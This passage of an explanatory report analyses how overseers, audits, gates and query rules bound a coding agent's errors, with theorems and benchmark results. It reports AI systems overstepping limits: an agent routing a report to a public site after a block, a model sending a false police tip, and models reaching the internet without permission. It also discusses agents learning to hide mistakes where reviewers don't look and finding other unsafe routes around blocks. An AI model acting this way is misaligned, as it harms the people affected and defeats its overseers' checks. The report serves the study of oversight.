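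The calculation assumes that the checks are independent and the auditor is reliable. Errors tend to cluster within a run, so checking one step from each of 300 runs is better than checking 30 steps from each of ten. The limit rises from 1% to 1.25% if the auditor notices only 80% of wrong steps, and to 7.3% if the auditor catches only 13.6%, as the testers did. The developer also has to repeat the audit after retraining the agent or changing the gate.

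Audit labels are also useful for training. If the reviewer labels a random 5% of unflagged steps and the developer counts each of those labels 20 times, the total loss is, on average, the same as if every step were labeled. This closes the first gap in the proof but makes the loss much noisier. Other rules, some with proofs, select more carefully which steps to ask about.

### What an intervention and a silence reveal

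The overseer's actions during an intervention show what to do in the states that follow, and the timing shows that something before the takeover was not good enough. Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer and colleagues presented in 2020, also learns from the steps where the overseer does nothing. The agent learns a value for each action under three constraints: steps that the overseer let pass must count as good enough, steps that led to an intervention must not, and during a takeover the overseer's action must rank above the alternatives.

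*RLIF* uses only the timing of the overseer's interventions. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then trains the agent on these rewards by reinforcement learning. The idea is that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that something went wrong, but an agent that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment. An agent trained to avoid interventions can learn not to get that close to a collision.

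The method assumes that the overseer usually intervenes when their own action would be clearly better than the agent's, by some measure of value, and seldom otherwise. The overseer can be better at judging actions than at doing the task themselves. The paper's bound on the agent's shortfall depends on whichever of these two abilities is better, while the bound for DAgger depends only on how well the overseer does the task.

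In simulation on the walking task Walker2d, RLIF reached 103% of the reference level and HG-DAgger 12%, while the overseer's own policy scored about 20%. When the same overseer intervened at random times, RLIF reached only 19%. The simulated overseer judged the agent with a value function that could be much better than its own policy, so these results show how much good timing helps but don't measure how well people time their interventions. In a test with a human overseer, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after about 20 minutes.

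People who interrupt coding agents often have other reasons. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. RLIF's reward would penalise the step before each of these interruptions, even when the agent had done nothing wrong. Developers could leave those cases out if users picked a reason from a short menu when they interrupted.

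An overseer's silence is informative only if they would have objected to a mistake. Suppose 2% of steps are wrong and the reviewer never objects to a right one. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, a step that passes in silence has a 0.2% chance of being wrong. If they catch 5%, as the testers did late in a session, the chance is 1.9%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the silence. Treating those steps as approved would teach the agent that nearly all of its mistakes were acceptable.

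Rewarding an agent for avoiding interventions can also teach it to make its mistakes where the reviewer doesn't look, because RLIF gives the same reward for this as for good work. To find out how far to trust a reviewer's silence, a developer can occasionally plant harmless fake errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the reviewer catches. Logs of which steps the reviewer opened would also help. A separate problem is that reviewers may react late, so the step just before an intervention may not be the one that prompted it.

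### Adjusting the threshold during use

A developer can also let a gate's strictness respond to its mistakes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with conformal decision theory, a method for keeping an average loss near a chosen target. Let λ be the strictness, α the target and η the step size. After each decision,

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

For a gate, ℓ_t would be 1 if a wrong step got through and 0 otherwise. Each miss makes the gate much stricter, and each clean step relaxes it slightly. Let λ̄ be a level of strictness at which every step goes to a safe fallback, such as a reliable overseer. The average loss over the first t + 1 decisions is then at most

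α + ((λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

With λ̄ − λ_0 = 3, η = 0.3 and α = 0.5%, the limit is about 1.6% after 1,000 decisions and 0.51% after 100,000. This limit holds for any sequence of situations, even if the developer replaces the agent halfway through.

The limit applies only to the average. Over 100,000 steps, a target of 0.5% allows 500 missed errors, and one of them could be deleting the database. Overman and Bayati write that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The method also depends on someone finding the missed errors. Finding them up to D steps late adds only D/(t + 1) to the limit, but an error that nobody finds counts as a clean step and makes the gate more lenient.

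### Whether blocking leads to new errors

Every calculation so far has taken the agent's errors as given, but a gate might also cause errors. When a gate blocks a command, the refusal becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that learned from a competent reviewer's records has seen few refusals, so it may be more likely to err in the steps that follow one. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis directly.

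The effect could cancel the benefit of the gate. Suppose, as before, that the agent starts with 20 errors and the gate catches three-quarters of all errors. If each block leads to half a new error on average, the total rises to 32, and the gate misses eight instead of five. If each block leads to one new error, each of the original 20 errors leads to more errors until the gate misses one, so 20 errors get through, the same number as with no gate.

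Some evidence is consistent with this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and it doesn't show that unfamiliar histories were the cause, since an agent that simply persists with its goal would behave the same way.

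One of Anthropic's internal incidents shows how an obstacle can lead to a worse action. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. The upload failed because of a technical fault, not a gate. Anthropic says that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

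A developer could test the hypothesis in a copy of the system where nothing can do lasting damage. Each time the gate fires, the developer would block the action or let it through at random, with equal probability. Reviewers would then label the next ten steps without knowing whether the action was blocked. If blocking causes errors, they should find more new mistakes after blocked actions than after allowed ones.

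## Rules for asking the overseer rarely

Most gates depend on a threshold that a developer has to tune. *Physical AI* points out that one such gate, ThriftyDAgger, works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk. Other rules for asking have proven limits on both the number of questions and the loss on steps where the agent doesn't ask.

A threshold can be set by a statistical method and still lack such a proof. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) have the agent finish a run alone and then ask only about states far from those the overseer has already labelled. To set the cutoff, they run the initial agent and choose the distance that, say, 5% of its states exceed. If later states came from the same distribution, the agent would ask about roughly 5% of them. But training changes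 the agent, and states within a run depend on one another, so Firouzkouhi and colleagues call this figure an idealised reference. On simulated robots, the rule matched the expert's performance with up to 96% fewer queries than DAgger. Even an exact query rate wouldn't limit the agent's mistakes in states close to the labelled ones.

### Asking when the likely answer is unclear

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves limits on both the number of questions the agent asks and its losses. The agent predicts how likely the overseer is to take each action, and asks only if an error in this prediction could change which action it ranks as most likely.

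The margin of a state is the probability of the overseer's most likely action minus that of the second most likely. If the reviewer would run the tests with probability 0.80, inspect the change with probability 0.15 and submit it with probability 0.05, the margin is 0.65. A small margin means that the overseer is almost equally likely to choose either of the top two actions.

The predictions come from an online regression method, which updates after every answer and has low regret against the best model in a class F. To measure its uncertainty, the agent considers every model in F that stays close to its past predictions on the steps where it asked. Let Δ be the largest distance between any of these models' predictions for the current state and the agent's own. The agent asks if

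predicted margin ≤ 2Δ

The factor of 2 is there because the leading probability could be too high by Δ and the runner-up too low by Δ. With a predicted margin of 0.5, the agent acts without asking when Δ = 0.1 and asks when Δ = 0.3.

Suppose F contains the overseer's true probabilities. With high probability, they are then always among the models the agent considers, so whenever it doesn't ask, it takes the overseer's most likely action. If a wrong step means any other action, the share m of errors that a gate misses is zero. The agent can still err on steps where it does ask, because in this algorithm it carries out its best guess first and the answer improves only later decisions. (For errors that nobody can undo, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove separate bounds.)

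### What the bounds count

The agent's target is π°, the policy that always takes the overseer's most likely action. Choose any margin g, and let K be the number of steps with a margin of at most g that π° would meet over N tasks. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds for a finite class are

total extra cost ≤ TK + T² ln|F| / g²

total questions ≤ TK + T² D ln|F| / g²

where D is the eluder dimension of F, a measure of how many different situations the agent may have to ask about.

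K counts only states that π° visits. This matters because an overseer may be confident in ordinary work but unsure in the odd situations a learner creates. K can leave out those situations because, as in the T²ε proof, the agent's run matches a run of π° until the agent first chooses differently. At that step the agent is still in a state that π° visits, and it must have asked there. If the margin was at most g, the step counts towards K. Otherwise the prediction was off by an amount of order g, and the low regret limits how often that can happen. After the runs separate, the agent may lose up to T and ask up to T more questions, which is why K is multiplied by T.

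For the coding agent, let T = 100, g = 0.5 and |F| = one million, and suppose π° never meets a small margin. The total extra cost is then at most about 550,000, so the average is guaranteed to fall to 1 per task only after about 550,000 tasks. With D = 20, the agent may ask up to 11 million questions, or one for every five steps of those tasks. Both totals grow with N only through logarithms, so questions eventually become rare, but only after a very large number of tasks.

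The bound is useless if every task has even one close call, because K then equals N and the extra cost can be T per task. Coding has many close calls that don't matter, such as choosing between two equally good search commands. A developer could remove those small margins by treating equivalent commands as one action before training.

Learning from noisy demonstrations can take exponentially many demonstrations here too, even if every margin is large. Sekhari and colleagues show that AggreVaTe-style training fails for the same reason, because it relies on the noisy overseer to finish the runs. In their experiment on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, their new method performed as well as methods that query the overseer at every step, with far fewer queries. CartPole is too easy to show how the method would do on long software tasks.

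### How many situations can still surprise

The eluder dimension, D, is the length of the longest list of situations where, for each one, some model in the class nearly agrees with the truth on all the earlier situations but differs clearly on this one. If the reviewer has 50 unrelated rules, one for each tool, knowing 49 of them doesn't help with the last, so D is at least 50. If the reviewer's choice depends on a weighted sum of d features, D is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, because a few well-chosen answers determine the weights.

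The eluder dimension can be far larger for neural networks. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proves that even a single ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero for every negative input, can have an eluder dimension exponential in the number of features. Such a unit can be zero everywhere except in one small region, so answers outside that region can't show whether it exists. With 20 features, weights of total length 1 and a required accuracy of 0.025, the paper's lower bound is 10 billion.

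This worst case may be too pessimistic, since *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a different algorithm that does better for the same kind of unit. But some dependence on a quantity like D is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues give a class of about 100 models for which any rule that asks fewer than about 100 questions over 10,000 decisions makes about 100 extra errors in some case.

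### Acting only as far as plausible models agree

The bounds above assume that each task starts afresh, so one ruined run doesn't affect the next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops this assumption. Its agent has a single unending run with no resets, and learns by asking the overseer along the way.

The agent starts with a list of models of the overseer, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the overseer acts, as STAGGER does. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. With α = 5%, the agent keeps a model with weight 0.09 if those above it add up to 0.90, but drops a model with weight 0.01 ranked below them.

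The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the overseer.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Submit the patch | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Deploy to customers | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
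| Ask the overseer | – | – | 0.15 |

The agent never deploys on its own here, because one plausible model assigns it zero probability of deploying. An agent that averaged the two models would sometimes deploy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that averaging is risky for this reason. In an unprecedented situation, an averaging imitator must give some probability to actions the overseer would never take, and a system that optimises for reward while staying close to the imitator can exploit this.

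If the true model of the overseer remains on the list, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the overseer would. The true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. This bound is 99% if w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more models on the list, so the agent asks more questions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar set of plausible theories, with a similar condition on α, to bound the probability that an action causes harm.

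### The limits on questions and rare events

Let q_t be the probability of asking at step t, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected value of (q_1³ + q_2³ + …) ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

A finite sum means that questions must become rarer over time, although they may never stop. But with ten actions and the values of w and α above, the limit is about 2 × 10³², which is too large to restrict any agent that could exist.

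The paper's toy example went much better. An imitator with about half a million candidate models chose restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the overseer an average of 487 questions, and no client left. About 12,300 steps per run called for a recommendation, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of them. The candidate models included the true overseer by design.

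A further theorem puts an upper bound on the agent's probability of events that would be unlikely if the overseer did all the work, such as the loss of a database. As long as the true model stays on the list, this bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the overseer does, but extremely slowly. For a 100-step run with the same values, the bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the overseer is less than about 10 to the power of minus 580 billion.

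An intermediate result in the proof is more useful. At each step, the agent and overseer together are at most 1 + q_t times as likely to take any given action as the overseer alone. If q_t never exceeds 0.1% over 100 steps, no event becomes more than 1.11 times as likely. If q_t can reach 5% at every step, an event can become 131 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million event could become a one-in-7,600 event.

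This comparison requires overseers to act the same way whether or not the agent did the earlier steps. The condition fails if a reviewer would read the log when doing the work themselves but skips it when the agent calls them at step 60.

The main assumption is that w is above zero, which means some model on the list must match the overseer exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings. They also say they have no general advice on estimating w, which a developer must do to choose α. The method is intractable for rich classes of models, so the 2024 paper could not test it as a safeguard.

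### Whether the number of questions can be smaller

In a reply to Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano gives a case where any safe rule must ask very often. Suppose there are a million equally plausible models and a million decisions, and at each decision one model disagrees with all the others. In one of these decisions, the model that disagrees is right and the majority's action is a catastrophe, but nobody knows which one. The agent has to ask every time, so the number of questions grows like 1/w, where w is the prior weight on the correct model. Errors in ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only like ln(1/w), which is about 14 here.

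Cohen agrees about the worst case but finds it far-fetched, since most wrong models would fail early and in large groups. Vanessa Kosoy sketches a rule that needs fewer questions, for an overseer with definite answers and two possible actions. It assumes that dangerous models, which predict well until they output something harmful, have a total prior weight of at most b. The agent acts if the surviving models for one action outweigh those for the other by more than b, or if all surviving models predict the same action. Otherwise it asks. The agent then asks on the order of ln(1/b) + b/w questions, or about 110 for b = 0.0001 and w = 0.000001.

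Christiano accepts the sketch for that case but thinks b/w could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The disagreement is about how much prior weight dangerous models have, and no theorem in the exchange settles it.

### Stopping when the environment changes

An overseer may not be available to answer questions at all. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that learns entirely from records and can stop partway through a task. The environment it works in may respond to actions completely differently from the one in its training records.

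The agent needs labelled runs from the training environment, which record what the overseer saw and did. It also needs unlabelled runs from the new environment, which record the states the same overseer passed through but not the actions. For a self-driving car, the unlabelled runs could be dashcam videos from a new city without the steering commands.

If the overseer always takes the same action in a given state, the method works as follows:

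1. Keep every policy that matches all the labelled actions.
2. Choose one of these as the agent's policy.
3. Use the unlabelled runs to choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. Let the agent work until a validator would act differently, then stop.

Stopping whenever any surviving policy disagreed would be safest, but the agent might hardly ever finish a task. Goel and colleagues prove that a few validators are enough. Each surviving policy might be the true overseer, so the validators should seldom object later than that policy would. Among 20 policies drawn at random from the same source, each is equally likely to object first, apart from ties, so the chance that a particular one objects before all the others is at most 1 in 20. This idea leads to a set of validators whose size depends on the tolerated rate of late stops, not on the length of the task.

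The guarantee covers two quantities: the share of runs in which the agent stops in the training environment, and its extra cost before stopping in the new one, as a fraction of the largest possible cost R. With n runs of each kind and 95% confidence, both are at most

6 × √(42 ln|Π| / n)

For a million candidate policies, getting both limits below 10% takes about 2.1 million runs of each kind, however long the tasks are. If even the best candidate departs from the overseer in a fraction x of runs, both limits grow by an amount of order √x. A mismatch in 1% of runs can therefore add about 10 percentage points to each limit, ignoring constants.

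Nothing limits how often the agent stops in the new environment, so after a large change it may stop in nearly every run. If an overseer can take over, they usually do so in a state they would have reached themselves, because the agent has made the same choices up to then. They therefore usually avoid the unfamiliar histories in which reviewers seem most likely to err.

The researchers tested agents on five simulated tasks. Each agent learned from 30 demonstrations, and the expert took over when the agent stopped. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the unaided agent and the expert these takeovers closed.

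| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Stops in the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These tests used an approximation that lacks the full guarantee. On every task except Pendulum, a simple rule based on how many trained policies disagreed did about as well. Training the validators to disagree on the unlabelled states mattered more. On BipedalWalker, validators that were near-copies of the agent closed only 16% of the gap. When the change was a single shove at the start of the walk, the method closed none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in training.

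### An unfamiliar deployment tool

Suppose the coding agent's company replaces its deployment script with a new tool. The old script sent changes to a test server, but the new tool sends them straight to customers unless the user adds a "staging" option. The reviewer would always add this option. The agent first encounters the tool at step 80.

| Method | What triggers a question or stop | What happens then | Premise that could fail unnoticed |
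|---|---|---|---|
| Sekhari and colleagues | The predicted margin is at most 2Δ | The agent's best guess goes ahead, and the answer helps next time | The class F contains the overseer's true probabilities |
| Cohen and colleagues | Plausible models disagree, and the agent asks with the leftover probability | The overseer chooses the action | The true overseer model has positive prior weight and stays on the list |
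| Goel and colleagues | A validator would choose a different action | The agent stops, and the overseer may take over | The unlabelled runs show the same overseer working with the new tool |

Under the first method, models that fit all the past answers will probably make different predictions about the new tool. Δ is then large, so the agent asks, but its first deployment may already have reached customers. A developer could make the agent wait for the answer before deploying, but the theorem covers the version that acts first.

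The Bayesian imitator waits whenever it asks, but it sometimes acts without asking. Suppose one plausible model always deploys to customers without the option and another does so 70% of the time. The agent then does so with probability 0.7, the lower of the two. If the true model were also among the plausible ones, that probability would be zero, because the reviewer never omits the option.

Both methods can fail silently if every model's input lacks important details. If the models receive only the word "deploy", they may all confidently predict the old command, so the agent doesn't ask. Since both methods learn only from the overseer's answers, nothing then corrects the mistake. Random audits of unflagged steps can reveal it, because they don't depend on the models' confidence.

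The stopping rule has a different weakness because it needs records of the reviewer using the new tool before the agent uses it. If the developer has only old records, or records from a team that uses the tool differently, the validators may all approve the wrong command. The screen may look normal again after the deployment, as the walker's later states did after the shove, and the agent carries on.

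The rule is also an awkward fit for coding agents, because their state normally includes every earlier command. A full history of the reviewer's work already shows the staging option, so the developer could train on that history. Unlabelled runs are useful mainly when logs preserve outputs and file contents but not commands.

If the developer knows that a tool is new, the simplest safeguard is to send its first uses to the reviewer regardless of what any model predicts. That doesn't help if the company changes what the old script does but keeps its name, because the state before the command looks the same as before, so the change doesn't trigger any of the three rules.

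## Overseers slower than the agent

A takeover or an answer limits the damage only if it comes before the agent has gone much further. The reviewer of a fast agent may take over a task several steps after it went wrong, which increases the damage within that task. Their corrections may also reach training only after the agent has finished many more tasks, so the agent can repeat the same mistake in those tasks.

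### Taking over late

The following bound isn't taken from the literature, but it follows from the handover argument behind uTε. Suppose the agent's first wrong action comes at step t and the overseer takes control L steps later, so the agent takes steps t to t + L. Compare this with a run in which the overseer takes over just before step t. Moving the handover back by one step adds at most u to the expected cost, because only one action changes hands. The two runs are L + 1 such moves apart, and no task can lose more than 1 on each remaining step, so

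extra cost ≤ the smaller of u(L + 1) and T − t + 1

For the coding agent with u = 2, an overseer who takes over immediately after the wrong action limits the extra cost to 2. With L = 10, the limit is 22. If the first mistake comes at step 95 of 100, the limit is 6 because only six steps are left. An overseer who blocks the action before it runs corresponds to L = −1, which makes the limit zero.

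The bound assumes that every step after the first mistake is wrong and equally harmful. If only three of the ten further steps are wrong, the limit falls to 2 × 4 = 8. Version control can also make later mistakes less harmful. Eleven bad edits in a row waste 11 steps, but the reviewer may be able to undo them all with one command, for a total loss of 12 steps.

L is measured in agent steps, so it depends on the agent's speed as well as the reviewer's. If the reviewer needs 30 seconds to react and the agent takes a step every three seconds, L is 10. If the agent works twice as fast, L rises to 20 and the limit to 42, even if the agent makes no more mistakes per step.

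A reviewer who reads more slowly than the agent works falls further behind as the task goes on. Suppose both start together, and the agent takes three seconds per step while the reviewer takes six. When the reviewer gets to the false diagnosis at step 12, the agent has finished step 24, so L = 12 and the limit is 26. The reviewer doesn't reach mistakes made after step 50 until the task is over.

### What late takeovers teach

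Late takeovers also make worse training data. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path and towards a tree. If the overseer takes control just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid hitting trees but may not learn to stay on the path. If it doesn't, it will keep veering off and needing intervention until the overseer takes over early enough to show how to correct the first small error.

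In their model, the overseer assigns a cost to each of the agent's actions and takes over when the total for the last w steps exceeds a threshold α. An attentive overseer has a low threshold, but distraction raises it, as does growing trust in an agent that has often recovered by itself. If each wrong step costs 1 and α = 10, the overseer takes over after the eleventh wrong step in a row, so L = 10 in the bound above. With w = 30 and α = 2, an agent that errs once every 20 steps can continue indefinitely without triggering a takeover.

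A long delay makes it hard to tell which steps caused the takeover. Expert Intervention Learning treats the steps just before an intervention as bad, but a window long enough to include the original mistake also includes many harmless steps. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), instead compares stretches of w steps. Suppose the overseer takes over when a stretch's cost exceeds a threshold, which can vary. If the threshold was 3 when they took over after stretch A and 2 when they let stretch B pass, then A's cost was above 3 and B's was at most 2, so A was worse. If the thresholds were swapped, A's cost was above 2 and B's was at most 3, so either could be worse and the method doesn't use the pair.

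From these comparisons, LfDI learns a cost for every action in every state. If C(A) and C(B) are the total learned costs of the two stretches, the model's probability that A is worse is

e^C(A) / (e^C(A) + e^C(B))

Training raises this probability for the pairs whose order is known. The agent then learns to copy the overseer in states where the overseer acted, and to choose actions with a low learned cost in all states, including those the overseer never labelled.

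After a takeover, the overseer chooses from four levels, ranging from a minor mistake to a crash they were too late to prevent, so they don't have to give an exact threshold. People supervised three simulated driving tasks this way. In the table, a run fails if the car collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side. Some roundabout and intersection runs neither fail nor finish.

| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
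|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance travelled (simulator units) | 510 | 928 |
| Highway | Runs that fail | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Runs completed | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout | Runs that fail | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | Runs completed | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection | Runs that fail | 45% | 40% |

The highway result is by far the strongest, and that task also had the most data, with over 2,200 interventions. At the intersection, the difference in failures is only slightly larger than one standard deviation. LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised. Without them, its failure rate on the highway was 50%, still well below HG-DAgger's 85%. When the researchers replaced the overseers' reports of their own lateness with preset levels, LfDI's failure rate was 58%.

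To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues also trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of interventions in Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, with a program as the overseer. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Late interventions show the agent how to recover from worse situations, but in this test that didn't make up for the missing early corrections. LfDI reached 3,863 on the long-delay data after only 150 interventions, a modest advantage over HG-DAgger given standard deviations of more than 300.

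To keep the learned costs realistic, LfDI adds random noise to the overseer's actions and teaches the model that the cost equals the size of the noise. Without this step, the highway agent failed in 99% of runs. The step would be hard to transfer to a coding agent because a change to a shell command has no obvious size, unlike a change to a steering angle. A small edit to a command may do nothing or delete a directory.

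But unlike a driver, a code reviewer who takes over at step 23 can scroll back and label step 12, where the false diagnosis appeared. This works only if they find the right step.

### Corrections that reach training late

The regret bounds for data aggregation assume that each round's labels arrive before the next round begins. In practice, an agent may complete dozens of tasks while earlier ones wait for review. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes how much this delay increases regret. Here, each task is one round, and d is the number of further tasks the agent completes before the labels for a given task arrive.

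The penalty from delay is smallest in the stochastic case, where every task is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Suppose a developer is choosing between two fixed versions of the coding agent, and one fails 10 percentage points more often than the other. If at most 50 results are outstanding at any time, the delay adds at most 50 × 0.1 = 5 expected failures, however many tasks follow. The learner stores results as they arrive, and an old result is as informative as a new one because all tasks come from the same distribution.

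The adversarial case makes no assumption about where the tasks come from. (No actual adversary is necessary.) If a method has a regret of at most f(N) over N rounds without delay, then with a constant delay d there is a method with a regret of at most

(d + 1) × f(N / (d + 1))

The proof uses d + 1 copies of the learner that take turns. Each copy gets its labels back before its next turn, so it learns as if there were no delay, but from only one task in every d + 1. Reaching the same average regret therefore takes d + 1 times as many tasks. For the coding agent with u = 2 and T = 100, data aggregation needed about 200 rounds, ignoring constants. With a delay of nine tasks, it needs about 2,000.

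No method can avoid this factor in general when each label shows how every candidate policy would have done, as an overseer's label does. The worst case is an environment that changes once every d + 1 rounds, because what the learner finds out about each block of tasks arrives too late to help with that block. Joulani and colleagues describe an earlier result by Mesterharm for learners that predict labels, a setting close to imitation learning. There too, delay multiplies the regret in the adversarial case and only adds to it in the stochastic one. More recently, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) studies delays for losses that curve upward, as Follow-the-Leader requires.

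The table shows how much regret adds to the bound on extra cost per task when uT = 200. It assumes that regret without delay is ln(1 + N) and omits constants.

| Delay d | 1,000 tasks, adversarial | 1,000 tasks, stochastic | 10,000 tasks, adversarial | 10,000 tasks, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 99 | 48 | 21 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

An agent in training is closer to the adversarial case, because each update changes the states it reaches and other people keep changing the software. A monitor that watches a fixed agent on a steady stream of similar tasks is closer to the stochastic case. The same reasoning applies within a task, where a learner that waits for labels on all T steps of a run has up to T − 1 labels outstanding. This is consistent with Li and Zhang's warning that whole-run labelling can multiply the number of labels by T.

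As with late takeovers, the delay is best measured by how much work the agent does before a correction arrives. An agent that completes 50 tasks on each of five working days accumulates 250 unreviewed tasks between weekly reviews, or 500 if it works twice as fast. If the uncorrected agent habitually wastes two steps on one task in ten, it wastes 50 steps before the first correction arrives, or 100 at the higher speed.

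A few very long delays matter less than a high average delay. If delays vary at random around an average of 100 tasks, Joulani and colleagues' bound on the expected maximum number of reviews outstanding at once is about 180 over 10,000 tasks, even if a few reviews take far longer. The theorem assumes that the length of a delay doesn't depend on what the learner did. But reviewers may well finish ordinary runs first and put off the strange ones, in which case the agent waits longest for corrections in the states where it most needs them.

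### A false police tip

In one 2026 incident, the delay was nearly three months. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

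CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the tip, and the company may have known about it for some of that time, so detection took at most 81 days. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it.

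No takeover was possible by then, because the task had ended long before. The spam filter limited the harm, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The delay before training could have mattered more, because an agent that completes 50 tasks a day would finish about 4,000 in 81 days without a correction for this mistake. Fortune reports that Anthropic is now modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

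### Pausing, batching and a faster first reviewer

Retraining takes time, but a developer can withdraw a dangerous ability immediately. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The agent can still do other work during such a pause.

Pausing the agent during a task sets L to −1 for each wrong action caught in time, and pausing between tasks until the labels arrive sets d to 0. Both leave the agent idle, and the bounds don't count that time. If a gate pauses the coding agent five times per task and the reviewer takes 15 minutes to answer each time, the task takes 75 minutes longer. The saved state can also become outdated if colleagues edit the same files while the agent waits.

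Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, built this kind of pause into a robot. A program predicts when the robot is about to fail, stops it and asks a person whether they agree with the prediction. If they do, the person moves the robot to a state from which it can continue. Ablett and colleagues point out that stopping suits only slow tasks, where little changes while the robot stands still. A coding agent editing a private copy of a project meets this condition, but one halfway through moving a live database may not.

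The predictor can also be late. FIRE stops the robot only after several suspicious steps in a row, since a single one is often a false alarm. Five wrong steps before the stop can raise the total cost by up to 5u. FIRE raises the required number of suspicious steps when the person rejects an alarm and lowers it when the person has to stop the robot themselves.

Batching lets the agent keep working. If the reviewer collects B tasks before each update, B replaces d + 1 in the adversarial bound. With B = 10 and 1,000 tasks, regret adds 9.2 to the bound on extra cost per task. If the review takes as long as ten more tasks, up to 19 are outstanding and this term rises to about 16. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but they don't waste labels, because the sampling error in DAgger's finite-sample bound depends on the total number of runs.

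Batches can also be large enough to contain rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the internet without permission. A first scan looked for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. At a minute each, a person would need over 150,000 hours to read those. But searching finished runs does not reduce L, because the tasks are already over.

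A faster first reviewer can act during the task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that Anthropic uses in its own testing, a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks the flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, who can then take hours to respond without adding to the damage. A false alarm ends the task unnecessarily, which is a small loss in a test and a larger one in a customer's project.

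If the task continues after a miss, the first reviewer's benefit depends on whether its errors are independent from step to step. Suppose a model blocks 89% of wrong actions, the share of planted dangerous commands that Claude Code's classifier caught, and a human intervenes ten steps after the first miss. With u = 2, the limit on the expected extra cost is 0.11 × 22 = 2.4 if the model, having missed a mistake, also misses everything that follows from it. If the model instead has a fresh 89% chance of stopping the deviation at each step, the limit is about 0.25. A false diagnosis that sounds plausible once will probably sound plausible again, so 2.4 is the safer figure for planning.

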